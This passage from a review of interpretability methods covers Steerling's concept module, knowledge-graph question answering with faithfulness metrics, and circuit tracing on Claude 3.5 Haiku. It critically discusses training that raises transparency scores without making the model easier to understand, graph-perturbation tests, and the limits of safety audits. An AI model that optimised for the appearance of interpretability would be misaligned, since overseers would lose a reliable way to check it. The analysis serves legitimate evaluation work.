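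To show where an output came from, the program searches the training chunks for those most similar to it. The February announcement describes this as finding the data that "drove the output". Madsen and colleagues claim only that the chunks are similar to the output, since measuring their influence would require estimating how the model would behave if it had been trained without them.

### How much of the score has a label

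On held-out text, the concept module accounted for an average of 0.876 of the score. The developers calculate this share by taking the absolute size of each of the three parts' contributions, then dividing the sum of the known and unknown contributions by the total. For "salt", the share would be (3 + 1.5)/6 = 0.75.

The figure includes unlabelled concepts, so it is only an upper limit on the labelled share. The labelled concepts could account for 0.8 and the unlabelled ones for 0.076, or the other way round. Unlabelled concepts have no description for a user to read. Someone could study one and name it after training, but the name would be a post-hoc explanation, which Steerling's design was meant to avoid.

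One of the company's experiments shows how much the figure depends on the unlabelled concepts. Madsen and colleagues compared two ways of storing the unlabelled vectors in models of about 1.5 billion parameters. The concept module accounted for about 0.90 of the score with a full set of vectors, and about 0.80 with a compressed set in which every vector was a combination of the same 256. The figure fell by about 0.1 even though the labelled concepts' alignment with their names was identical. Steerling uses the compressed version, which needs much less memory.

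A high concept contribution can also hide the fact that the residual decided the outcome, as in the loan example, because a word's score matters only relative to the scores of other words. "Salt" and "sugar" might each get 5 points from the concept module because both belong in recipes, while the residual gives 1 point to "salt" and 0.5 to "sugar". The module would account for at least 83 per cent of either score, but the residual would put "salt" ahead. The program could explain the choice properly by using the same arithmetic to divide the difference between the two scores into concept and residual parts.

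### Steering as a test of the concepts

A more demanding test is to change a concept and see whether the text changes as expected from its label. Steering changes a concept by adding its vector to the hidden state in successive layers. The result is not exactly predictable, because later layers process the altered state.

Madsen and colleagues compared steering to naming and describing the concept in the prompt, using 72 randomly chosen concepts. Mistral Small gave each continuation two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for the quality of the writing. The combined score in the table is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, which is low if either average is low. The first three rows are for the model after pretraining, its first and longest stage of training.

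| Method | Concept expressed | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but it produced worse writing and had a lower combined score. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers injected them. Steerling uses one set of weights to detect a concept and a separate vector for the concept's effect on the output, so injecting the vector does not necessarily trigger the detector. For those concepts, training had not connected the two quantities that shared a label. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of steering during pretraining.

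The developers also report that the known and unknown parts became entangled. L_indep stayed low for about two thirds of pretraining, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. By then, the developers were masking most of the text and replacing fewer of the model's own concept estimates. When both parts carry the same information, an explanation may attribute an effect to a labelled concept that unlabelled concepts could equally have produced.

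The heavy masking appears to have damaged the model's general knowledge too. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The training data also contained too little mathematics and code for the model to do well in either.

The developers addressed these problems in mid-training, which added 150 billion tokens to the original 1.2 trillion. They used lighter masking and more mathematics and code, gradually stopped substituting correct labels, and deleted 30 per cent of the residual instead of 10. They also limited each prediction to 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts, so that users would have fewer contributions to inspect.

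The developers injected concepts in short exercises and trained the model to respond. One loss trained the concept's detector to activate, and another trained the model to raise the probability of the concept's characteristic words. The MMLU score rose from 29.8 to 46.4 per cent, and accuracy on school-level mathematics problems rose from 14.0 to 44.4 per cent. L_indep fell from 1.907 to 1.546, but rose to 2.863 when they later trained the model to follow instructions.

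The combined steering score also improved but remained slightly below the score for prompting the earlier model. In a shorter trial, mid-training without the steering exercises raised the concept rating from 1.072 to 1.208. The exercises added only another 0.036, but they improved the quality rating from 0.989 to 1.139.

After such training, successful steering is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the concepts. A model that has learned to write football words whenever it receives the football vector will pass the test, even if that vector has little effect on how it normally writes about football.

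Steering can also affect unrelated words. When the developers subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, the scores of words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose. They fixed this by lowering only the scores of words that the concept promotes. Steerling has 134,928 concept vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the vectors must overlap, and injecting one partly injects others. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless say that the module avoids superposition because each concept has its own vector. Giving each concept its own vector does spare them from having to recover the vectors after training.

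### The cost at larger scales

If interpretability reduces a model's abilities, the reduction could grow with the model's size. To test this, Madsen and colleagues trained models of various smaller sizes with and without a concept module, in both left-to-right and diffusion versions. They concluded that the module reduces performance by a small, fixed amount. A curve fitted to the smaller diffusion models with the module predicted a validation loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72 (lower is better).

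The prediction is fairly close, but it is based on a limited set of runs. Madsen and colleagues say their experiments cover three orders of magnitude of compute, yet the budgets they list for the smaller models with concepts differ by a factor of only about 31. Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of those models. The concept module also made up 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest models, compared with 4 per cent in Steerling. The researchers acknowledge that this probably made the smallest models perform worse and so exaggerated the improvement with scale.

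They report a more surprising result as well, that all four measures of interpretability improved with compute. Some of this evidence is weak:

- **Concept contribution** includes the unlabelled concepts. The compute curve predicted 0.915 for Steerling, and the actual value was 0.876.
- **Concept loss** was 0.002, as predicted, but almost any sensible guess gives a low value when nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent. Atlas's network assigned about eight concepts to each chunk in its own test. A program that ignored the text and gave every concept that average frequency would have a loss of about 0.0023.
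- **Independence loss** was 1.55, better than the 2.16 that the compute curve predicted. A second curve, which used the numbers of parameters and training tokens separately, predicted 0.62.
- **Known concept alignment** was 3.77, against predictions of 3.87 and 3.97. It improved mainly with the amount of training data.

Guide Labs gives more informative evidence on detection, an AUC of 96.2 per cent, which is how often the model gives a higher activation to a case where a concept is present than to one where it is absent. If the same rate held among the concepts for a single text, about 1,280 absent concepts would on average rank above each present one. Ismail and colleagues found that detection accuracy stayed flat across three model sizes, while the separation between parts improved. Scale therefore does not seem to make concepts less interpretable, but the claim that larger models become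 easier to understand needs better evidence.

The table compares Steerling's average benchmark scores with those of open models of similar size. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute as Steerling.

| Model | Base model, 7 benchmarks (%) | After instruction training, 6 benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
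| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scores roughly 10 per cent below the average of the other six, as Madsen and colleagues say, but nearly 16 points below the best. After instruction training, Steerling falls further behind, scoring almost 12 points below the average of the other five. The other models differ from Steerling in data and design, so the comparison cannot establish how much of the gap is due to the concept module. Measuring that would require a model of the same size trained on the same data without the module.

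### Training for the appearance of transparency

The developers trained Steerling to match Atlas's labels, reconstruct its hidden state from concepts and keep the known and unknown parts separate, then used closely related measures for part of their interpretability evaluation. This training may improve the scores without making the model easier to understand. For example, the unlabelled concepts can raise the concept contribution by absorbing more of the residual.

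Alignment was the only measure without its own training target until the steering exercises, which trained the model to promote characteristic words for each injected concept. Any effect was small, as alignment rose only from 3.73 to 3.77 over all of mid-training.

Madsen and colleagues' narrower definition does not cover the whole model, so it is a fair reply to the objection that the 32 layers are unexplained. It does not answer doubts about the labels, because interpretation and coverage are part of the definition. Their fixed vocabulary is a better argument for the approach, because two training runs would use the same 33,732 concepts, which sparse autoencoders cannot guarantee.

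All these results come from the company that built the model, but it has released the base model's weights and code, so other researchers can test the concepts more rigorously. They could remove both the unknown part and the residual, and measure how well the model predicts from its labelled concepts alone. They could also train a small version on concept labels assigned to text at random. If its concept contribution and accuracy were about the same, those figures would be poor evidence that the real labels have meaning. Tests with random concept layers exposed the same problem with using accuracy as evidence in image classifiers. To look for leakage, researchers could round each labelled activation to 0 or 1, as Skirzyński and colleagues did with the robots and birds, but they would have to hold the residual fixed so that it didn't cancel the change.

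## Language models that answer from a knowledge graph

Steerling's labelled concepts are numbers inside the network. Developers can also leave the network unchanged and keep facts outside it, in a knowledge graph that a language model consults for each question. This approach, called knowledge graph question answering, is appealing because anyone can read and correct a stored triple. *Towards Improving Interpretability of Language Model Generation* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a store as a memory that people can read and write, and concludes that it lets users understand how the model generates its output. That follows only if the output depends on the triples. A language model has usually learned many of the same facts in training, so it may rely on that training even when the prompt contains the right triples.

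### Two ways to use a graph

*PathMind* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides these systems into two groups, one of which retrieves paths from the graph and adds them to the prompt. A path is a chain of triples, such as Best Actor Oscar → winner → Colin Firth → worked with → Tom Hooper. In *Reliable Reasoning Path* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a language model generates sequences of relations that fit the wording of the question, and a separate network generates others that fit the structure of the graph. Another component then ranks the paths and drops redundant ones.

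The selection of paths matters because true facts can mislead. In an example from *PathMind*, the question is which company competes with Amazon. One path shows that Amazon and Walmart both invest in retail, which suggests that they compete. Another shows that both are partners of Google, which might suggest that they cooperate.

In the other group, the language model is an agent that moves through the graph. It starts from an entity in the question, looks at the relations leading from it, follows a few of them, and repeats this until it has enough information to answer. Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph, both from 2024, work this way. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) presents another such system, CCoR.

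The systems differ in how much they leave to the language model. *Encoder-Free Knowledge-Graph Reasoning with LLMs via Hyperdimensional Path Retrieval* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compares several by stage. The table shows two of those systems, along with the paper's own PathHD and CCoR.

| System | What proposes the paths | What ranks them | What produces the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG (retrieved paths) | Language model | No language model | Language model |
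| Think-on-Graph (agent) | Language model | Language model | Language model |
| PathHD (retrieved paths) | Search of the graph | Comparison of vectors | Language model |
| CCoR (agent) | Language model | Language model | Database query, unless the search fails |

PathHD calls the language model only once. The model receives a numbered list of paths and must return a short answer, the numbers of the supporting paths and a brief rationale. An auditor can't tell from the citation alone whether the answer came from the cited paths, because the same model writes both and could answer from memory, then cite whichever path agrees.

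### Which American directors?

Liu, Zhou and Wang explain CCoR with a question that asks for American directors who have worked with a winner of the Oscar for Best Actor. An agent that walks from entity to entity first finds 97 winners. To keep the search manageable, it retains only three entities at each step, so it discards 94 actors before looking up any directors and can no longer reach a director who worked only with those 94. If it chose the three at random, it would have a 72 per cent chance of missing a director who had worked with ten of the winners. The model tries to keep the most promising entities, but it can infer little from an actor's name about which directors he has worked with. Some entities do not have a readable name. Adrien Brody, for example, may appear only as "m.0f4vbz", and the agent may skip him because it cannot tell who he is.

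Suppose the agent still reaches Steven Spielberg and Tom Hooper. It must now remove anyone who is not American, a step that earlier agents left to the language model's memory. In the example, the model wrongly labels Hooper, who is British, as American and keeps him in the answer. The path displayed for Hooper would be correct, because he did work with a winner, but it would not include the nationality check, where the mistake occurred.

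CCoR searches for relations instead of entities. At each step the language model scores the available relations, keeps the best three and extends the chain with the top one, saving the others in case it has to go back. It then judges whether the chain is correct so far and whether it has reached the kind of thing the question asks for. Here it chooses "winner" and then "worked with". The actors remain an unknown in a database query:

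(Best Actor Oscar, winner, ?actor)
(?actor, worked with, ?director)

The database follows all 97 winners, so the model never has to choose among them. The chain has now reached directors, but part of the question remains. The model rewrites that part as "Among all directors, who is from America?" and builds a second chain, the constraint chain:

(?director, nationality, America)

The answer is the set of directors who satisfy both chains. If the graph records Hooper's nationality correctly, he drops out.

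The language model still determines which relation expresses "worked with", whether the question contains a constraint, and whom the constraint describes. If it applied "American" to the actors instead of the directors, the query would run without error and return directors of any nationality who had worked with American winners. A reader who knows the notation could see this mistake in the query, but if the model answered from its training alone and got Hooper's nationality wrong, there would be no such record of the error.

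If CCoR cannot build the constraint chain, the language model filters the directors from memory. If CCoR cannot build the main chain, the model answers the whole question from memory.

One benchmark question asks for the team that Nate Robinson played for and whose fight song is "Bow Down to Washington". Think-on-Graph made 32 calls to the language model and Plan-on-Graph made 30, but both ended up relying on the model's memory and answered "University of Washington", which is not a team. CCoR found eight teams linked to Robinson, checked their fight songs in the graph and returned Washington Huskies football after six calls. This worked because someone had recorded the song in the graph as the football team's, and the same query would have found nothing if the song had been recorded only as the university's.

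### Scoring where an answer came from

Liu, Zhou and Wang assign each answer to one of three states:

- **Structured** (weight 1): the answer comes entirely from executing a query on the graph.
- **Synthesis** (weight 0.5): the graph supplies part of the result, such as a list of candidates, and the language model completes it from memory.
- **Parametric** (weight 0): the language model answers from memory alone.

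The Knowledge-Grounded Rate (KGR) is the average weight over all N questions:

KGR = (1/N) × Σ w(aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the state of answer i and w is its weight. If a system answers six of ten questions in the structured state, two by synthesis and two from memory, its KGR is (6 + 1 + 0)/10 = 0.7.

Accuracy is a separate measure. F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it found. Multiplying the two measures gives Faithful-F1:

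Faithful-F1 = KGR × F1

With an F1 of 0.6, the system in the example would have a Faithful-F1 of 0.42.

The table gives results, in percentages, on two question sets, WebQSP and CWQ. Most WebQSP questions are simple, while most CWQ questions contain a constraint. Both sets use Freebase, a large public knowledge graph.

| Language model and method | WebQSP F1 | WebQSP KGR | WebQSP Faithful-F1 | CWQ F1 | CWQ KGR | CWQ Faithful-F1 |
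|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, no graph | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, no graph, step by step | 46.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Think-on-Graph | 57.5 | 56.5 | 32.5 | 41.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Plan-on-Graph | 64.0 | 63.3 | 40.5 | 42.2 | 37.1 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, CCoR | 78.0 | 90.4 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 69.1 | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Think-on-Graph | 56.3 | 56.4 | 31.8 | 37.3 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
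| DeepSeek-V3.1, Plan-on-Graph | 64.6 | 62.8 | 40.6 | 41.4 | 35.8 | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, CCoR | 73.5 | 86.1 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 74.2 | 44.7 |

Liu, Zhou and Wang compared systems running on an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, on four benchmarks by how often they gave at least one right answer. This measure is lenient because naming one correct director would count as full success on the Oscar question. The figures for Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph come from those systems' own papers.

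| Method | WebQSP | CWQ | QALD10 | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph, step by step | 60.5 | 38.6 | 47.9 | 33.2 |
| Think-on-Graph | 76.2 | 58.9 | 50.2 | 68.7 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 82.0 | 63.2 | not reported | 76.5 |
| CCoR | 85.1 | 66.0 | 67.9 | 79.8 |

CCoR was the most accurate of the agents throughout. Some specially trained systems did better. One had an F1 of 60.6 on CWQ, compared with 57.5 for CCoR, although the paper describes CCoR as the most accurate on that dataset.

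The first rows of the larger table show that a language model with no graph can earn nearly 48 points on WebQSP. The paper does not break down accuracy by state, so the published figures give only a minimum for how often the earlier agents were right without full support from the graph. The share of structured answers cannot exceed the KGR, so those answers can contribute at most that many points of F1. On CWQ with GPT-4.1-mini, at least 10.9 of Think-on-Graph's 41.2 points (41.2 − 30.3) must have come from answers that relied at least partly on memory. The same calculation gives 5.1 of 42.2 points for Plan-on-Graph. On a sample of 500 CWQ questions with constraints, the minimum was 24.6 of 48.8 points for Think-on-Graph, 15.2 of 51.6 for Plan-on-Graph and 0.4 of 62.3 for CCoR. The true amounts are probably higher, since some structured answers must have been wrong.

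Liu, Zhou and Wang conclude that faithfulness and accuracy improve together. Their comparison of systems supports this, but on the sample of 500 constrained questions, all three agents had a higher F1 and a lower KGR than on CWQ as a whole. The comparison of systems also partly reflects a known difference in design, because a system that judges constraints from memory can earn at most half credit on a constrained question.

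The best evidence for the constraint chain comes from a test that removed it and left the language model to filter the candidates from memory. On CWQ, KGR fell from 69.1 to 49.8 and F1 from 57.8 to 52.0. Checking constraints in the graph therefore makes answers more accurate as well as easier to verify. The smaller fall in F1 suggests that the model's memory, though wrong about Tom Hooper, was often right about constraints.

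Faithful-F1 is also flawed, because it can give the same score to systems whose correct answers come from the graph and systems whose correct answers come from memory. Suppose one system answers five questions correctly from the graph and five wrongly from memory, while another answers five wrongly from the graph and five correctly from memory. Both have an F1 of 0.5, a KGR of 0.5 and a Faithful-F1 of 0.25, although none of the second system's correct answers has any support. Multiplying weight by accuracy for each question before averaging would give the first system 0.5 and the second 0.

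### What a correct path leaves open

In CCoR's structured state, the query is the computation that produces the answer, so it passes the test of nativeness as an explanation. It also passes the test of agreement for changes to the facts. If someone changed Hooper's nationality to American, the same query would have to return him. However, KGR does not measure why the language model chose "worked with" over some other relation. The model could produce the same query from the question's meaning or because the relation's name resembled a word in the question, and both runs would score 1. Explaining the choice would require evidence from inside the network.

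When a language model writes the answer, even a correct path through the graph is weak evidence that the model used that path. *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (2024) counts a model's written reasoning as faithful if the graph contains a matching path from the question to the answer, but a model could pass this test by recalling the answer first and then writing a valid path to it. *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to judge whether correct answers came from the retrieved information, and reports that at least 90 per cent did on each of two benchmarks. This method can show that an answer agrees with the retrieved facts, but not whether the model would have given the same answer without them.

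The wording of an answer is poor evidence that the model used facts from the graph. *OntoKG-EQ* (2026) cites experiments by Ahmad and Khan in which removing the graph hardly changed how well answers matched the reference text, even though the answers could no longer be traced to evidence. To find out whether the facts caused an answer, researchers have to change them and run the model again.

### Scrambling the graph

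In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested an earlier generation of models on altered graphs. These models combined BERT, an early language model, with a second network that processed part of ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. To explain their answers, the models displayed the graph paths that received the most attention. The researchers trained each model on the real graph, froze the model, then altered every edge in the graph and tested the model again. For example, they might change the relation in (child, at location, classroom) or connect "child" to an unrelated entity.

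The table shows the accuracy of one model, MHGRN, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The second-to-last row uses relations chosen by a program trained to make them as implausible as possible while keeping the model's accuracy high.

| Graph during the test | CommonsenseQA (%) | OpenBookQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (text-only model) | 53.4 | 62.0 |
| Original | 57.2 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped at random | 53.4 | 67.3 |
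| Relations replaced by the least plausible ones | 52.2 | 67.6 |
| Edges connected to other entities | 52.2 | 67.0 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.0 | 67.6 |
| Relations replaced by the trained program | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| Graph network's output set to zero | 54.0 | 66.4 |

On OpenBookQA, deleting almost the entire graph lowered the score by 0.4 points. Setting the graph network's output to zero still left 4.4 of the 6 points that the graph had seemed to add, so most of that gain did not depend on any fact in the graph when the model answered. A graph path shown beside such an answer is therefore very unlikely to be the reason for it. On CommonsenseQA, simple alterations to the graph removed the whole gain, so the model did depend on the graph's content. But the trained program kept more than half of the gain with relations that made little sense to people, which suggests that the model did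 not use the relations as a person would.

Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate the top-scoring paths for questions that the model had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1 for relevance to the question and answer, paths from the original graph received only 0.08 and 0.11 on the two data sets, and paths from the scrambled graph received 0.12 and 0.10. The raters agreed with one another only slightly, but they found little use in either set of paths.

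Current language models read triples as text and depend on them much more. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 125 questions about facts in Wikidata. In one condition, each prompt contained 50 triples, including those on the path that a correct query would follow. In another, all 50 were triples for a different question. Some prompts told the model to use only the supplied facts, and others let it use its own knowledge too. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

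| Facts in the prompt | Supplied facts only | Own knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

When the models could use only the supplied facts, almost all of their accuracy depended on having the right ones. When they could also use their own knowledge, they still reached an F1 of 0.231 with the wrong graph. Nearly all of this came from memory, since F1 was 0.551 on questions that a model could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others. Answers to the first group of questions are harder to explain. If the model would have given the same answer without the graph path, the path may have contributed nothing, or it may have been one of two sufficient reasons, and removing it does not show which.

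Canedo also kept the answer path and replaced only the surrounding triples. Accuracy changed by 0.003, but the share of cited triples that appeared in the prompt fell from 0.914 to 0.888. A developer who measured only accuracy would have missed this drop. Even a perfect share would show only that the model cites triples from the prompt, not that it used them to answer.

The wording of the prompt affects the results of these tests. Canedo initially found that graphs made answers worse when a question required three or four steps, but later retracted the finding. The models with a graph had been told to use only the supplied facts, while those without one could use their memory. When both received the same instruction, the graph helped on questions of one to three steps, and the result for four steps was inconclusive. The table still has a similar mismatch, because the 0.299 figure comes from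 a third wording. Canedo also warns against comparing 0.579 with 0.627, since the two prompts produce answers in different formats and the format affects the scoring.

Replacing all 50 triples cannot show which one mattered. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) presents a system that removes single entities, relations or sections of a path and explains the answer by listing the parts whose removal affected it. This comes closer to the test of agreement, although a fact may appear unimportant because another path supports the same answer. *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (2026) uses a further control, which keeps the entities and shuffles the relation labels. If the answers remained as good, the model would probably be responding to which names appear together and ignoring how they are related.

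Changing a fact is more informative than deleting it, because the model's memory and the graph then give different answers. If the graph stated that Hooper was American, a model that relied on the graph would include him and one that relied on memory should not. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports experiments of this kind, with one altered edge and two-step questions. Models often kept to what they had learned in training, but in other cases they made the opposite mistake and relied too heavily on the altered fact. The setting was artificial, but the questions were also simpler than most real ones.

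### When the graph is wrong or incomplete

An answer can come entirely from the graph and still be false. If the graph wrongly recorded Hooper as American, CCoR would include him in its answer, the query would be a faithful explanation, and the answer would count as fully grounded. The query would lead a reader to the false triple, but finding out who entered it would require sources and logs, which Hertling noted few graphs keep.

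People are also checking fewer of the triples. According to *TRIAGE* (2026), language models increasingly build the graphs themselves by extracting facts from text, and developers usually notice a fault only when it produces a wrong answer. A graph built this way can contain the kind of false statement it was meant to prevent. Canedo raises a related concern about who can write to a graph, because the models tested gave no sign that the triples they were given were wrong. The triples were irrelevant ones taken from other questions, so the experiment does not measure how well a deliberate attack would work.

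Tests that introduce errors into the graph or the starting entities give mixed results. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports that a program for checking medical answers performed worse after researchers deleted 20 per cent of the graph's entities or added 20 per cent false edges. *S-Path-RAG* (2026) reports that its question-answering system kept 92.1 per cent of its F1 after researchers replaced between 20 and 80 per cent of the correct starting entities with similar wrong ones. This is good for users who only want answers, but those who want an explanation also need to know whether the system recovered the right part of the graph or the language model answered from its training, and the F1 score doesn't distinguish the two.

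Random damage may also be unrealistic. *The Mechanism Matters* (2026) points out that real graphs probably fail in clusters, for example by losing every relation of one type or every fact about one entity. If a graph had no nationalities for directors, CCoR's constraint chain would fail on every question about directors' nationalities, and the language model would judge from memory again.

Partial gaps are harder to notice. In Canedo's data, the 50 triples contained the answer for 76 of the 82 questions with one or two steps, but for only 16 of the 43 longer ones. CCoR's query leaves out a director with no recorded nationality, just as it would a foreign one, and she does not appear in the explanation. The program could reduce this problem by running a second query for directors who worked with a winner but have no nationality in the graph, and listing them separately as undecided.

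## Reading a reasoning graph out of a trained language model

When CCoR cannot find a fact in its knowledge graph, the language model answers from memory, and the user gets no record of how it did so. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried to recover such a record from inside a language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model.

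Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or by having memorised a similar sentence. To find out which, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active inside the network and their effects on one another. An edge in this graph represents how much one part of the computation contributed to another, rather than a fact about the world as in a knowledge graph. The features come from analysing the model after training, whereas Steerling's developers fixed its concepts beforehand.

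### From activations to features

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the overlapping directions in a hidden state. Its encoder turns the hidden state x into a long list of feature activations z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each activation by a vector belonging to that feature and adds up the results:

z = f(W x + b), x̂ = Σ zⱼ dⱼ

Here W and b are learned numbers, f sets weak activations to zero, dⱼ is the vector of feature j, and x̂ is the reconstruction. A common form of training minimises

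‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises using many features. If a hidden state is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the vector (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder can describe the state with a single feature of strength 5.

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and usually a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each word. Anthropic's researchers used a transcoder, a network related to the autoencoder that receives the MLP's input and is trained to produce the MLP's output. It therefore imitates a step of the computation, whereas an autoencoder only reproduces the state it receives.

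In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, which shortens the graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it misdescribes the original model if that model builds up the signal step by step.

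The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each position. Researchers labelled each feature by reading passages in which it was active and looking at the words it promoted, then grouped related features by hand, for example under "Texas".

### From features to a graph

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoder features gives a replacement model whose errors build up from layer to layer. For each prompt, the researchers add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's approximation. These differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which have no label or explanation. The researchers also fix attention at its values from the original run. The corrected model exactly matches the original's output on that prompt. As with Steerling's residual, adding back whatever is missing guarantees the match, so the match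 is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

With attention fixed, the effects of features on one another simply add up. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the weight connecting it to t. The total input to t is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Texas" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". It contributes 3. If "say a capital" contributes 2, "Dallas" contributes 1 directly and an error node contributes 0.5, the total is 6.5, and somewhat less than half of it came through Texas.

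The program repeats this for every active feature, back to the words of the prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the program deletes those with little influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues could usually remove nine tenths of the nodes while losing only about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. Pruned graphs still often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and the published diagrams are versions simplified by hand.

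In the Dallas graph, the "Dallas" features activate "Texas", the "capital" features activate "say a capital", and "Texas" and "say a capital" both lead to "say Austin". Haiku therefore seems to identify the state first and then its capital. But the graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the two-step path is only part of the explanation.

### Replacing Texas with California

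The graph describes the corrected copy, so the researchers had to test it on Haiku itself. They first inhibited each group of features. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku output other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching group of "California" features. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places other than US states, though some needed a stronger injection.

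This is good evidence of causation because Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, and the graph predicted a particular new answer, not just that something would change.

The design of the experiments weakens their validity. A transcoder feature is normally zero or positive, but Lindsey and colleagues inhibited features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, which puts the model in a state it would not otherwise reach. They also tended to try the change at several layers and report the layer with the largest effect. Some of the agreement between the results and the graph is automatic, because the procedure holds the altered features fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer have to match the graph. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

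The graphs also predict broad effects better than exact ones. Haiku adds 36 and 59 along separate paths, some for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98, which is about the right size and ends in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should give 92, but Haiku answered 91.

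Ameisen and colleagues measured this more generally by making the same changes in the corrected copy and in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a long path through a graph is less reliable than any single link in it.

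### How much the graphs leave out

The method gave the researchers "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and Lindsey and colleagues say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

The transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. For a smaller model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues also ran the replacement model without corrections. Its most likely next word matched the original's on half of the tested prompts, all of which the original had completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. So the features capture much of the computation, but far from all of it.

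Sometimes a graph leaves out the part of the computation that matters. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. The method also treats attention as fixed and does not explain it. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature marking B as the correct option, but did not show how the model had used attention to identify the right date. By default, the graphs also omit inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names switch off, and it may invent an answer because these features are inactive.

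Labels can also be wrong or misleading. One of the "Texas" features responds to law and government in Texas, but that is unrelated to why it helped produce "Austin". Many features seemed to mean "say 'during'", but when Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active for all twelve. In the addition study, unlike in most subjects, they could check every label against all the two-digit sums, and they found that they had made numerous mistakes when they relied on example texts. For example, they had labelled a feature for "6 plus 9" as "a sum ending in 5".

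Lindsey and colleagues report that, when the method works, a trained person can often see the main mechanism within ten minutes and the overall picture within an hour or two. They base this on their own impression rather than a controlled comparison. They warn against relying on the graphs to show that a model is safe, because an audit would be quite likely to miss the computation that mattered.

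### Random directions that score nearly as well

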